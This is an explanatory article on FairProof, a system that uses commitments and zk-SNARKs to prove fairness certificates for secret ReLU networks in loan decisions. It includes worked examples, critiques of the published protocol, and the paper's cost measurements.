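# FairProof: zero-knowledge proofs for verifiable fairness of neural networks

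## Checking a model whose weights stay secret

FairProof is a cryptographic system for checking the fairness of a neural network whose owner keeps its weights secret. Its standard example is a bank that uses such a network to decide on loans. The bank keeps the weights secret for legal or commercial reasons, so an applicant who is refused cannot find out whether, for example, gender changed the decision. With FairProof, the bank sends the applicant a number, called the fairness certificate, along with the decision. Everyone whose other details lie within that distance of the applicant's gets the same decision, whatever their gender. The bank also sends a proof that it computed the number correctly from weights it fixed before serving its first customer. The applicant can check this proof without seeing the weights.

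The system comes from *FairProof*, a 2024 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna. Chhavi Yadav, Amrita Roy Chowdhury and Kamalika Chaudhuri at the University of California, San Diego, wrote it with Dan Boneh of Stanford. An earlier version won the best paper award that year at a privacy workshop of ICLR, another machine-learning conference.

### The trouble with sending in an auditor

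The usual way to check a model from outside is a statistical audit, in which a third party runs a batch of test cases through the model and compares the outcomes, such as approval rates for men and women. Yadav and colleagues consider this a poor way to check a secret model. The auditor needs a reference dataset, and the result can depend on the dataset. Customers must trust the auditor to report honestly, and the bank must trust it to keep quiet about the details of the model that the audit leaks. In their conference slides, Yadav and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Casper and others to question whether anyone can audit a model rigorously through queries alone.

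Yadav and colleagues' remaining objection, which they call model swapping, seems the hardest to answer. Even a careful auditor tests only the model that the bank connects that day. The bank can replace it the next morning, or run one model for some customers and another for the rest. Yadav and colleagues want a guarantee of model uniformity, meaning that the bank uses the same model for every customer. A regulator could reduce the other problems with an agreed dataset and a confidentiality contract, but test queries, however many, can't show that the model that passed the audit is the one the bank later uses to refuse a loan.

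FairProof uses the applicant's own query as the test case, and the applicant (or anyone the applicant asks) does the checking, so it needs no auditor or audit dataset. Unlike an audit, a certificate about one person can't reveal a gap in approval rates across the whole customer base.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Two cryptographic tools do the work. A commitment deals with model swapping. The bank feeds its weights, together with some random digits, into a public procedure and publishes the short string that comes out. The string has two properties:

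- Hiding: the string reveals nothing about the weights.
- Binding: the bank cannot find a second set of weights that gives the same string.

The bank has to publish the string before it deploys the model. Every later proof refers to that string, so a bank that switched to other weights could no longer produce proofs that pass. Yadav and colleagues take this part from earlier cryptographic work and leave implementing the commitments outside the scope of their paper. In practice, model uniformity also depends on all customers checking their proofs against the same published string, because a bank that could show different strings to different people could still use two models.

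A commitment alone proves nothing about the model's fairness. To prove fairness while keeping the weights secret, the bank needs a zero-knowledge proof, an idea from the 1980s. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) observed that proofs usually reveal more than they need to. For example, one can prove that a road network has a round trip visiting every town exactly once by showing the route, but then the listener also learns the route. The paper defined zero-knowledge proofs as proofs that convey nothing except that the statement is true.

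More exactly, there are two parties, a prover and a verifier, and a procedure P that both of them know. The prover holds a secret input w and wants to convince the verifier that P(w) = 1, that is, that w passes the test. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the word "witness" for the secret w and "instance" for the public data that w has to fit. In FairProof the bank is the prover and the customer the verifier. The witness contains the weights. The instance contains the customer's details, the decision, the certificate and the commitment string, and P tests whether all of these agree with the weights. Yadav and colleagues list the properties that such a protocol must have:

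- Completeness: if P(w) = 1, an honest prover can convince an honest verifier.
- Soundness: if P(w) is not 1, a cheating prover fails, except with negligible probability, whatever it does.
- Zero knowledge: even a cheating verifier learns nothing about w beyond the fact that P(w) = 1.

Soundness protects the applicant, and zero knowledge protects the bank.

A fairness certificate was already known to have a zero-knowledge proof in principle, but it was unclear how much computation the proof would take. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof, assuming secure encryption is possible. NP contains the statements that anyone can check quickly once they hold the right witness, and "these weights give this certificate" is one of them.

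In early zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier sent random challenges and the prover answered them, which would be awkward for a bank with a million customers. FairProof uses a zk-SNARK, which Wong, in *The missing explanation of ZK-SNARKs*, describes as a zero-knowledge proof that is non-interactive, general-purpose and succinct. The proof is a single short message that the bank can attach to its letter, and it is quick to check. Generating it is slow, and the bank has to do that work.

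### Everything has to become arithmetic

The prover has to rewrite the claim as an arithmetic circuit, because a zk-SNARK library cannot process an ordinary program. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes such a circuit as a sequence of additions and multiplications over a finite field, the whole numbers modulo a large prime. FairProof's circuits run on gnark, an open-source library from Consensys. Consensys' *Circuit APIs* documentation gives a toy example, a proof that one knows a solution of x³ + x + 5 = y. With y = 35 public and x = 3 secret, the circuit computes x³ with two multiplications, adds x and 5, and requires the result to equal y. The proof convinces a verifier that the prover knows a suitable x without disclosing it.

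Polynomials suit this format well. So do the weighted sums inside a neural network. Much else that programmers take for granted suits it badly.

Comparison is the most important case. In a finite field the numbers wrap around (the largest one plus 1 is 0), so "less than" has no meaning in terms of addition and multiplication. To compare two numbers, the circuit has to split them into binary digits, and gnark has no native operation for this. Consensys' *Compiler hints* explains that the prover works out the digits outside the circuit and supplies them as extra inputs. The circuit then requires each digit to be 0 or 1 and their weighted sum to equal the original number. Because the numbers are some 250 digits long, this takes many constraints, the equations that the prover must satisfy. For Achronyme, another circuit language, *Operators & Costs* lists 2 constraints for an equality check and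 about 760 for a less-than check. The figures for gnark will differ, but less-than checks need more constraints there for the same reason.

A neural network makes many comparisons because its basic non-linear step, the ReLU, checks each number against 0, keeping it if it is positive and replacing it with 0 if it is negative. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that such non-linear functions are often the main source of the prover's work. The other difficulty is number format. Weights are decimals, but a finite field has only whole numbers, so most systems round the weights to a fixed number of places, and the circuit's output can differ slightly from the original network's.

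Square roots, which appear in any formula for straight-line distance, are also awkward. RareSkills' *compute then constrain*, a tutorial for circuit programmers, notes that computing a root using only additions and multiplications would make the circuit unreasonably large. Instead, the prover finds the root by ordinary means, and the circuit squares it and compares the result with the original number. Checking an answer this way often takes far less computation than finding it, and much of the skill in circuit design lies in finding such checks.

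Yadav and colleagues point out that circuits also have no built-in support for priority queues, lists from which a program always takes the smallest entry next. GeoCert, the search algorithm behind FairProof's certificate, uses one. They consider finding a fairness algorithm that fits these restrictions their main contribution. That fit depends on the geometry of ReLU networks.

### A ReLU network is linear in pieces

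Each hidden unit of a ReLU network computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The unit is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise. If we fix which units are on, each "on" unit outputs z and each "off" unit outputs 0, so the whole network becomes one linear function (a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant).

The activation code lists which units are on, with one bit per unit. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) shows how to get from a code to a region of input space. Each bit gives one linear inequality, since it fixes whether the unit's sum is above zero or at most zero. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a flat-sided region called a polytope, which is the set of x with Ax ≤ b, where A and b collect the coefficients. Some textbooks reserve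 the word for bounded regions, but FairProof's definition also covers the unbounded regions that a ReLU network can have. The polytopes fill the input space and overlap only along their boundaries.

A facet of a polytope is a face with one dimension fewer than the space, where one of the inequalities holds as an equality. Two polytopes that share a facet are neighbours. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019), which introduced GeoCert, proves that the codes of two neighbours differ in exactly one bit, because crossing the facet switches exactly one unit on or off. The proof needs the weights to be in general position, meaning free of exact coincidences. A network with the units ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(2x − 2) does not meet this condition, since both units switch at x = 1. Yadav and colleagues state the one-bit rule without the condition, though such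 coincidences have probability zero for weights drawn at random from a continuous range.

With m hidden units there are 2^m conceivable codes. Many match no input, but the number that do still grows fast, and Woods and colleagues consider listing all the polytopes generally infeasible, even for small networks.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a bank whose network has two inputs. One is x, an ordinary number such as a rescaled measure of debt. The other is s, a sensitive feature (an input that should not affect the decision), which is either 0 or 1. There are three hidden units and one output score:

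- h1 = ReLU(x − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(−x − 3)
- h3 = ReLU(s + 1)
- score = 3 − 2·h1 − h2 − h3

The bank approves the loan if the score is above 0. (Classifiers more often have one output per class and pick the largest. With two classes, the difference between the outputs plays the part of this score.)

The unit h3 is on for both values of s, because s + 1 is 1 or 2. The other two depend on x alone. Below −3, h1 is off and h2 equals −x − 3, so the score is 3 − (−x − 3) − (s + 1), which simplifies to x + 5 − s. The same substitution gives the other pieces:

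| Range of x | Activation code (h1, h2, h3) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| below −3 | 011 | x + 5 − s |
| between −3 and 1 | 001 | 2 − s |
| above 1 | 101 | 4 − 2x − s |

The facets lie at x = −3, where the second bit changes, and x = 1, where the first bit changes. Only one bit changes at each facet, as the rule requires. The codes 011 and 101 differ in two bits, and their polytopes do not touch. No input has both h1 and h2 on, since x would have to be both above 1 and below −3. The score does not jump at the facets, because the formulas on either side both give 2 − s there.

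The decision changes where the score reaches zero, which happens at x = −5 and x = 2 for s = 0, and at x = −4 and x = 1.5 for s = 1. No unit switches at these points, which lie inside the polytopes with codes 011 and 101. Adding the inequality that the score be at least 0 cuts each of these polytopes in two and turns the points into facets, called boundary facets because the decision changes there. Woods and colleagues make this cut when they explain a network's decisions, and Jordan and colleagues prove that the region with a single decision is again a set of polytopes that fit together face to face. For s = 0 the region of approval has three pieces, from −5 to −3, from −3 to 1 and from 1 to 2, with ordinary facets at −3 and 1 and boundary facets at −5 and 2. The one-bit rule does not apply at a boundary facet, because the activation code is the same on both sides.

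This bank's decision sometimes depends on the sensitive feature s. At x = 0, the score is 2 for s = 0 and 1 for s = 1, and the bank approves both applicants. At x = 1.8, the scores are 0.4 and −0.6, so it approves the first applicant and refuses the second, although they differ only in s. The second applicant could not learn this from the refusal letter alone.

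## The fairness certificate: what it says and how it is computed

The refused applicant at x = 1.8 has a specific complaint: someone with the same debt and a different value of s got the loan. A general principle behind such complaints comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who ask that a classifier treat similar people similarly. They assume a distance d(x, y) that expresses how alike two people are for the task at hand, and a classifier M that gives each person a probability of each outcome. The classifier is fair if every pair of people satisfies

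D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Two applicants at distance 0.1 may then have approval probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, but not 0.6 and 0.8.

FairProof's networks answer yes or no, so Yadav and colleagues turn the question round and ask how far one can move from a given person before the decision changes at all. A model f is ε-individually fair at a person x* if

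f(x) = f(x*) for every x with d(x, x*) ≤ ε.

The largest ε for which this holds is the true fairness distance at x*, and the certificate is meant to be a lower bound on it. FairProof defines d as the straight-line (l2) distance over the non-sensitive features, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Sensitive features have weight zero, so two applicants who differ only in gender are at distance 0.

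FairProof certifies local individual fairness, which is a property of the model at one person. Global individual fairness is a guarantee over all possible inputs. FairProof's condition could not hold globally for any useful network, because for any positive ε, some possible input lies within ε of the decision boundary. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that certifying one customer at a time gives no assurance before the bank deploys the model.

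Group fairness, the equality of a statistic such as the approval rate between groups, neither guarantees individual fairness nor follows from it. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that serves the right proportion of a minority but deliberately picks the wrong people from it, so individuals are treated unfairly even though the rates are equal. A bank that ignores s and approves everyone with x below 2 treats like applicants alike, but it approves women at a lower rate than men if the women who apply have more debt.

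### One search per slice

Yadav and colleagues base their algorithm on research on robustness, which measures how far an attacker must move an input to change a classifier's decision. Robustness counts movement in every feature, whereas the fairness distance ignores the sensitive ones. Yadav and colleagues therefore fix the sensitive features at one combination of values, s. This leaves a slice of the input space in which the two distances are the same. A robustness algorithm can then find ε_s, the distance from the applicant's other details to the nearest change of decision in that slice. The bank repeats the search for every combination and reports the smallest ε_s.

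To slice a polytope, the algorithm treats the terms for the sensitive features in each inequality as constants and moves them to the right-hand side. In the bank's network, the approved part of the polytope with code 101 satisfies 2x + s ≤ 4. This becomes 2x ≤ 4 for s = 0 and 2x ≤ 3 for s = 1.

The method needs a finite list of sensitive values and runs one search for each combination of them. Two genders, five ethnic groups and a yes-or-no entry for disability make 20 searches per applicant. Exact age is a continuous number, so the bank would have to sort it into bands to include it.

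### Searching outward with GeoCert

Within a slice, the obvious method is to measure the distance to every boundary facet and keep the smallest. There can be far too many of them, so Yadav and colleagues use GeoCert, which starts at the applicant and works outward:

1. Find the polytope that contains the applicant and put its facets in a priority queue, each with its distance as its key.
2. Take out the facet with the smallest key.
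3. If it is a boundary facet, stop and return the key.
4. Otherwise open the polytope on the other side, unless the search has already opened it, add its facets to the queue and go back to step 2.

For the applicant at x = 0 and the slice s = 0, the search starts in the polytope with code 001, whose facets lie at x = 1 and x = −3, so the queue holds the keys 1 and 3. The search first removes the facet at x = 1. The decision does not change there, so the search opens the next polytope and finds the boundary facet at x = 2. The queue now holds the keys 2 and 3. The search removes the boundary facet and stops without opening the polytope below x = −3.

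In the slice s = 1 the first steps are the same, but the boundary facet lies at x = 1.5. The two slices give 2 and 1.5, so the certificate is 1.5. Everyone whose x is less than 1.5 away from 0 gets the loan, whatever their s. (At exactly x = 1.5 with s = 1 the score is 0, and the bank refuses.)

A small certificate is weak evidence of bias. Suppose another bank ignores the sensitive feature s and approves when 2 − x is above 0. An applicant at x = 1.9 gets a certificate of 0.1 because they are only 0.1 from the threshold. The certificate depends on both the sensitive feature's influence and the applicant's distance from the threshold, and the applicant cannot tell how much each contributed.

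Jordan and colleagues prove that GeoCert returns the exact distance, mainly by showing that facets leave the queue in order of distance. A straight line from the applicant to any newly found facet must first cross a facet that was already in the queue, so the new facet cannot be closer than the one just removed. The first boundary facet to leave the queue is therefore the nearest.

The search has to look at every polytope that comes within that distance, which takes exponential time in the worst case. Jordan and colleagues timed GeoCert on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Computing the exact straight-line distance took an average of 4.8 seconds for a network with 70 hidden units and 21.9 seconds for one with 40, so the number of units alone does not determine the running time.

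### A cheaper distance that is still safe

Computing the exact distance to a facet requires solving a constrained quadratic problem, since the nearest point has to lie within the facet's edges. Proving in zero knowledge that the solution is correct would take a lot of computation. FairProof instead measures the distance to the facet's hyperplane, the flat surface that extends the facet without limit. For a hyperplane a·x = b, this distance is |b − a·x*| / ‖a‖, which takes only a few arithmetic operations.

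For example, a facet in the plane could lie on the line x2 = 1 between x1 = 3 and x1 = 5. The line is at distance 1 from the origin, but the nearest point of the facet is its end at (3, 1), at distance √10, or about 3.16. The hyperplane distance never exceeds the exact one, because the hyperplane contains the facet. In the two-input bank example, each slice is a line and each facet is a single point, so the two distances are equal.

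Jordan and colleagues' proof does not carry over directly, because the search may no longer remove facets in increasing order of their keys. It might remove a facet with key 2, open the polytope behind it, and there find the facet from the example, which has key 1. Yadav and colleagues still base their proof of the lower bound on the GeoCert theorem, but a direct argument avoids this problem.

Let p be the nearest point in the slice where the decision changes, and let t be its distance from the applicant. At any stage before the search ends, let q be the point where the straight line from the applicant to p first leaves the polytopes that the search has opened, or p itself if the line never leaves them. The point q lies on a facet still in the queue, because the search added that facet when it opened the polytope, and if it had removed the facet, it would have opened the polytope beyond or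 stopped. Since q is at most t from the applicant, the facet's exact distance is also at most t, and its key is no larger. The search always removes the smallest key, so every key it removes is at most t, including the one it returns.

The reported ε_s is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest decision change in the slice. It is exact when the first facet out of the queue is a boundary facet, because the distance from the applicant to the nearest hyperplane bounding the surrounding polytope is also the distance to its nearest facet, as Jordan and colleagues show. If a boundary facet comes out later, the bound may be loose. Yadav and colleagues publish no comparison with the exact distances, so it is hard to say how much the shortcut loosens the bound.

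### When the slices disagree

The printed paper has a gap in the step from slices to certificate. In each slice, the search looks for the nearest change from that slice's decision, which may differ from the decision the applicant received.

Suppose a bank approves when 2 − x − 5s is above 0, and an applicant has x = 0. For s = 0, the score is 2 and the decision changes at x = 2, so the distance in that slice is 2. For s = 1, the score is −3 and the decision changes at x = −3, so the distance is 3. The bank reports the smaller distance, 2, as the certificate. Yet changing s alone turns an approval into a refusal, so the true fairness distance is 0.

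The same error occurs for the applicant at x = 1.8 from the earlier example. The decision changes at x = 2 in one slice and at x = 1.5 in the other, so the certificate is 0.2, although s alone determined the decision. The error can be much larger. If a bank approves when 50 − x − 100s is above 0, s alone determines the decision for everyone with x between −50 and 50, yet an applicant at x = 0 would get a certificate of 50.

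None of the printed algorithms detects this, because none compares decisions across slices. FairProof's certification algorithm takes the minimum over the slices, and the full protocol proves each search separately. The protocol's last two checks are VerifyMin, which confirms that the reported value is no larger than any slice's value, and VerifyInference, which confirms the decision for the applicant's own features. The paper's definition of soundness rules out a valid proof when someone within distance ε gets a different decision, but in these examples an honest bank that follows the printed protocol would produce such a proof. The paper's proceedings page lists no erratum, but the released code may contain a check that the printed algorithms lack.

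A small extra check fixes this. For every combination s, the bank also proves that the applicant's other details, combined with s, lead to the decision the applicant received. If any combination leads to another decision, the bank reports 0. VerifyInference already proves a decision for one input, so the bank could run it once per slice. With this check, the minimum is correct, because anyone closer than ε to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant's copy in that person's slice, and that copy gets the same decision as the applicant.

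### The experiment with fair and unfair models

Yadav and colleagues tested whether the certificate can distinguish fair models from unfair ones. Earlier work had found that overfitting makes models less fair and regularisation makes them fairer, so they produced both kinds by varying weight decay, a training penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero. They trained the "unfair" models without weight decay and the "fair" ones with values between 0.2 and 10.

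They used three standard datasets. Adult is about predicting income and Credit about predicting loan defaults, both with gender as the sensitive feature. German contains loan applications, and its sensitive feature is whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 4 and 2 units or of 8 and 2. For each model, Yadav and colleagues computed certificates for 100 randomly chosen test points and reported these means:

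| Dataset | Fair (4,2) | Unfair (4,2) | Fair (8,2) | Unfair (8,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 9.64 | 0.33 | 15.35 | 0.25 |
| Adult | 20.26 | 0.51 | 10.72 | 0.65 |
| German | 8.41 | 0.41 | 10.42 | 0.37 |

The differences are far too large to be chance, as the certificates within each model had a standard deviation of about 1 or less. Whether the differences measure fairness is less clear. Weight decay shrinks the weight on income or debt as well as the weight on gender, and a flatter network tends to change its decision further from the input whether or not it uses gender. The labels "fair" and "unfair" come from the training setting, and the paper gives no separate measure of discrimination, such as how often the decision changes when only gender does. The printed algorithm would not reveal such changes either, because of the gap between slices.

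The paper also doesn't report accuracy, which seems to matter because the certificates are large. If someone has a certificate of 20, anyone in the same slice who gets the other decision must be at least 20 away. Yadav and colleagues standardised each feature to a standard deviation of 1, so the squared difference between two random people averages 2 per feature. With 14 independent features, about as many as Adult has before encoding, two people are typically √28, or 5.3, apart. A certificate of 20 therefore leaves little room for anyone in the slice to get the other decision.

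A rough calculation suggests that the fair (4,2) Adult model may well give nearly everyone of the same gender the same decision. Let q be the share of people of one gender who get the rarer decision. Then a share 2q(1 − q) of all pairs within that gender get different decisions. The model's published certificates all exceed 17, so the people in each of these pairs must be more than 17 apart. The squared distance averages about 28 over all pairs, so 2q(1 − q) × 17² can be at most 28, which means q is at most about 5%.

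This depends on the number of inputs, which Yadav and colleagues do not report. If they split each category, such as occupation, into separate yes-or-no columns, Adult could have around a hundred inputs. Two people would then typically be 14 apart, which is still less than 20, but the calculation would no longer show that the model must be lopsided. The certificates for Credit and German are too small for the same calculation to show anything.

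A model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this definition. Dwork and colleagues noted that a classifier also meets their fairness condition if it gives everyone the same probabilities, so they chose, among the classifiers that meet the condition, the one that minimizes its owner's expected loss. FairProof certifies a finished model and leaves accuracy to the bank, which has an incentive not to refuse everybody. A high certificate would be more informative if the bank also had to publish the model's accuracy or approval rate.

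### Proxies, scales and fairwashing

The certificate also depends on which features count as sensitive. Suppose a bank removes ethnicity from its inputs but keeps the postcode, and members of one ethnic group live mostly in a few districts. The bank can refuse everyone in those districts and still issue large certificates, because changing only a person's ethnicity does not affect the decision. For this reason, *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls it too permissive to count people as similar only when their non-sensitive attributes match.

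Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to prevent such redlining by placing comparable people from different districts close together. The nearest equivalent in FairProof would be to declare the postcode sensitive too. It would then need a slice for every combination of postcode and the other sensitive features, and a national lender would face thousands of searches per applicant. Counterfactual fairness instead compares applicants with the people they would have been if their ethnicity had been different, including any effect on where they live. That requires a causal model of how ethnicity affects the other features, which straight-line distance does not provide.

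Even without proxies, someone has to choose the scale. Standardising makes one standard deviation of income count as much as one of age, which may be wrong for a loan. If the bank in the worked example recorded x in units half as large, the certificate of 1.5 would become 3, though no decision would change. Certificates from two banks are therefore comparable only if both use the same features and scales. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They suggest that the distance be public, and that a regulator impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Yadav and colleagues also allow a domain expert to supply the distance, but their experiments use the plain one.

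In their impact statement, Yadav and colleagues write that they do not consider local individual fairness the perfect measure and doubt that one exists. They also warn that there may be ways to game the system and make an unfair model look fair, which is called fairwashing. A bank that decides by postcode could do this without breaking any cryptography, since every certificate it issued would be correct under that definition of fairness.

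## Proving the certificate in zero knowledge, and what it costs

The applicant at x = 0 now has a certificate of 1.5 but has to trust the bank that it is correct. The bank could prove this by repeating the whole certification algorithm inside a circuit. However, that algorithm begins by listing every polytope of the network, which Yadav and colleagues consider too much computation to repeat for every applicant. In FairProof, the bank runs the search outside the circuit and then proves a few facts about the polytopes that the search opened.

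### Before the first applicant

The bank does part of the work once, in an offline phase before it deploys the model. It commits to the weights, lists the polytopes and stores a representative point for each polytope and facet. A representative point is any input inside the polytope or on the facet. In the worked example, x = 0 can represent the polytope with code 001, and x = 1.25 can represent the one with code 101. The facet at x = 1 is a single point in each slice, so that point is its representative.

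To show that a polytope belongs to the committed network, the bank runs the polytope's representative point through the network inside a circuit. This gives the activation code, which determines the polytope's inequalities. The calculation does not involve the applicant, so the bank can generate this proof in advance, along with the proof of the linear function that the network computes on each polytope. Distances depend on the applicant's details, so the bank has to prove them in the online phase, after the query arrives.

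### The checks on one search

For the applicant at x = 0 and the slice s = 1, the bank proves the following steps:

1. Starting polytope: the circuit runs x = 0 and s = 1 through the committed weights and gets the code 001. From the code it derives the inequalities x ≤ 1 and x ≥ −3.
2. Distance: the circuit computes the distances to the two facets, which are 1 and 3.
3. Order: the search removed the facet at x = 1 from the queue, so the circuit confirms that 1 is no larger than 3.
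4. Boundary: at x = 1 the score is 2 − 1 = 1. Since this is not 0, the decision does not change there and the search has to go on.
5. Neighbour: the representative point x = 1.25 gives the code 101, which differs from 001 in one bit. The circuit also confirms that the facet at x = 1 belongs to both polytopes.
6. End of the search: the new polytope has a facet at distance 1.5, which is less than 3. The score at x = 1.5 is 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, so this is a boundary facet and the slice's result is 1.5.

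The search in the slice s = 0 gives 2. Finally, the bank uses VerifyMin to prove the certificate of 1.5 and VerifyInference to prove the decision.

The neighbour check prevents the bank from inventing a polytope that lacks an inconvenient facet, or from opening the wrong one. (The printed pseudocode rejects a facet only if it is missing from both polytopes. This looks like a slip, because the text requires the facet to belong to both.)

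The order check replaces the priority queue. An ordinary program would keep the queue in a heap, a partly sorted tree in which it can find the smallest key by moving a few entries. A circuit's wiring is fixed in advance, but the positions a heap reads and writes depend on the secret distances, so the circuit would have to allow for many possible positions at every step. FairProof's check only compares the facet's distance with every other distance on the list, regardless of how the bank found the facet. A list of 20 facets takes 19 comparisons. Because the list grows during the search, the total number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of facets.

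The boundary check relies on a network's two outputs, or logits, being equal everywhere on a boundary facet. In the worked example, equal logits correspond to a score of 0. The circuit has to confirm that the representative point lies on the facet. Otherwise the bank could pick a point slightly inside the polytope, where the logits differ, and pass off a boundary facet as an ordinary one. The search would then continue and could return a larger certificate.

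As printed, the check counts a facet as a boundary only if all the logits are equal. This is correct for two classes, and Yadav and colleagues explain it for a binary classifier. With three classes, the decision also changes where only the two highest logits are equal, such as 5, 5 and 1. The printed check would not count that facet as a boundary, so the certificate could be too large.

Rounding could cause the same error with two classes. If the boundary lies at x = 5/3, a decimal can only approximate it, and the two logits may differ in the last digit. An implementation would need some tolerance, which Yadav and colleagues do not discuss.

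### What the proof guarantees and what it gives away

Yadav and colleagues define soundness as a game in which a cheating bank chooses the weights, the applicant's details, a decision, a certificate and a proof. The bank wins if the proof passes even though the decision is wrong or someone within the certified distance gets a different decision. They claim that the bank wins with only negligible probability. They argue that each check recomputes its result from committed values, so a bank with a false polytope or distance would have to open a commitment to a second value, which the binding property rules out. This argument supports the individual checks, but the full claim also requires comparing decisions across slices, which the printed protocol does not do.

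The game also assumes that someone has generated the proof system's public parameters honestly. Yadav and colleagues name only gnark, for which Consensys lists two proof systems, Groth16 and PLONK. Groth16 needs a separate setup for each circuit, while PLONK can reuse one setup for many circuits. With either, anyone who kept the secret random numbers from the setup could forge proofs, so the applicant needs some assurance that the bank did not run the setup alone.

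The zero-knowledge claim is that the applicant cannot tell a real proof from the output of a simulator, a program that does not have the weights. The simulator receives only the decision, the certificate and the number of facets that the search removed from the queue in each slice. If the claim holds, the proof reveals nothing else about the weights. The architecture is already public. In the worked example, the applicant would learn that the search removed two facets in each slice, so it crossed one ordinary facet before reaching a boundary.

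This definition covers one query at a time. If the bank sent the same stored offline proof to two applicants, they could compare them and learn that their searches had opened the same polytope. To avoid this, the bank would have to re-randomise the proofs or generate new ones.

The certificate itself reveals more. In one slice of a linear classifier with d features, the decision boundary is a hyperplane u·x + c = 0, scaled so that u has length 1. The certificate at x is then |u·x + c|, and the applicant learns the sign of u·x + c from the decision. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, c and the d entries of u. With d + 1 queries that do not all lie on one hyperplane, the applicant can solve for the boundary exactly.

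For example, suppose a bank approves applicants when 3x1 + 4x2 − 10 is above 0. It refuses applicants at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with certificates of 2, 1.4 and 1.2. The certificate of 2 and the refusal at (0, 0) give c = −2. The certificate falls by 0.6 when x1 rises by 1 and by 0.8 when x2 rises by 1, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The boundary is therefore 0.6x1 + 0.8x2 = 2, which is the bank's rule divided by 5.

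If there are several slices, the applicant has to choose queries for which the minimum comes from the same slice. A ReLU network has many boundary facets, but the calculation works on each of them. In each slice, FairProof reports the distance to the hyperplane of the boundary facet that ended the search, even when the true distance is larger. Queries close together often end at the same facet, and d + 1 of them then determine its hyperplane. Someone who sees only decisions can also map the boundary, but needs many more queries because each loan decision gives only one bit.

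Yadav and colleagues also warn that gaming the system might expose the model's weights, and they call for research on this. The bank could round its certificates down. VerifyMin, as printed, would accept the rounded values because it does not require the reported number to equal the minimum. The bank could also limit how many queries each customer makes, though customers could pool their certificates.

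### Minutes to prove, seconds to check

Yadav and colleagues timed FairProof on an Intel i9 processor with 28 cores, using a single thread. They ran 100 random test points for each of six models and reported these means:

| Model (hidden layers) | Facets removed | Online proving (min) | Offline proving (min) | Total proving (min) | Verification (s) | Proof size (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
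| German (2,4) | 13 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 1.83 | 0.78 | 43 |
| Credit (2,4) | 25 | 2.08 | 1.11 | 3.19 | 2.09 | 52 |
| Credit (4,2) | 28 | 3.52 | 2.31 | 5.83 | 3.21 | 76 |
| Adult (8,2) | 38 | 3.94 | 1.34 | 5.28 | 2.98 | 181 |
| German (4,2) | 40 | 4.90 | 3.61 | 8.51 | 4.58 | 98 |
| Adult (4,2) | 41 | 3.94 | 1.72 | 5.65 | 4.09 | 100 |

For every model, an applicant downloads less than 200 KB on average and waits a few seconds to verify the proof. The bank does most of the computation, as one would expect with zk-SNARKs.

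The 1.17 minutes that Yadav and colleagues report in their introduction is the online time for German (2,4), the fastest of the six models. The other German model also has six hidden units, but arranged as (4,2), and it takes 4.90 minutes online and 8.51 in total. Their fairness experiment used only the (4,2) and (8,2) shapes, so they published no certificates for the (2,4) shape.

UCSD's machine-learning blog gives maximums of about 4 minutes for proving and 3 seconds for verification. Those figures match the averages for Adult (8,2), but German (4,2) exceeds both.

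The offline column probably counts only the offline proofs that each query used. Yadav and colleagues report it as an average over queries, with a standard error, whereas a one-time pass over the whole network would give a single figure. A bank that prepared proofs for every polytope in advance would do more work than this, but only once.

The times may also leave out the time needed to tie each proof to the published commitment, because Yadav and colleagues treated implementing commitments as outside the scope of their paper. With so few weights, this step could add little time.

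Most of the variation comes from the length of the search. The online time is between 5 and 7.5 seconds per facet for all six models. At that rate, a search that removed 1,000 facets would take between 83 and 125 minutes. A larger network would probably take longer per facet, because there would be more inequalities to derive for each polytope and longer lists to compare in the order check.

The work also takes longer with more sensitive features. All six models have one sensitive feature with two values, so the figures cover two slices. A bank with the 20 combinations of gender, ethnic group and disability from the earlier example would need ten times as many searches. If each search took as long as in Adult (4,2), the bank would spend about 40 minutes on each applicant.

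Some applicants would wait much longer than others. For Adult (8,2), the total proving time averages 5.28 minutes with a standard deviation of 3.62 minutes, and the proof size has a standard deviation of 219 KB, which is larger than its mean. Yadav and colleagues do not say whether they timed the "fair" or the "unfair" models. The choice could affect these figures, because the search has to reach further for a larger certificate and may cross more facets.

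The bank could shorten the wait by using more processors. Once it has run the search, it knows every polytope and distance, so it can generate many of the proofs in parallel. With 28 cores, the 4.90 minutes for German (4,2) could at best fall to about 10 seconds, although the total computation would stay the same.

It is less clear which check a programmer should try to speed up, because the sources disagree about which is slowest. Yadav and colleagues report that the boundary check takes the longest for every model, on the query with the median proving time. The bank runs this check for every facet it removes, and it involves many comparisons. UCSD ML's post names the neighbour check instead. Part of the neighbour check happens offline, so the two accounts could be consistent if the post includes offline work, but the post gives no breakdown.

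### Why the network has to stay small

The largest network in these experiments has ten hidden units, which allow at most 2^10 = 1,024 activation codes. With 100 units, the limit is 2^100, or about 10^30. Only a small fraction of these codes match any input, but a single hidden layer of 100 units with 14 inputs can still produce up to about 5 × 10^16 polytopes. Listing that many at a million per second would take more than 1,600 years.

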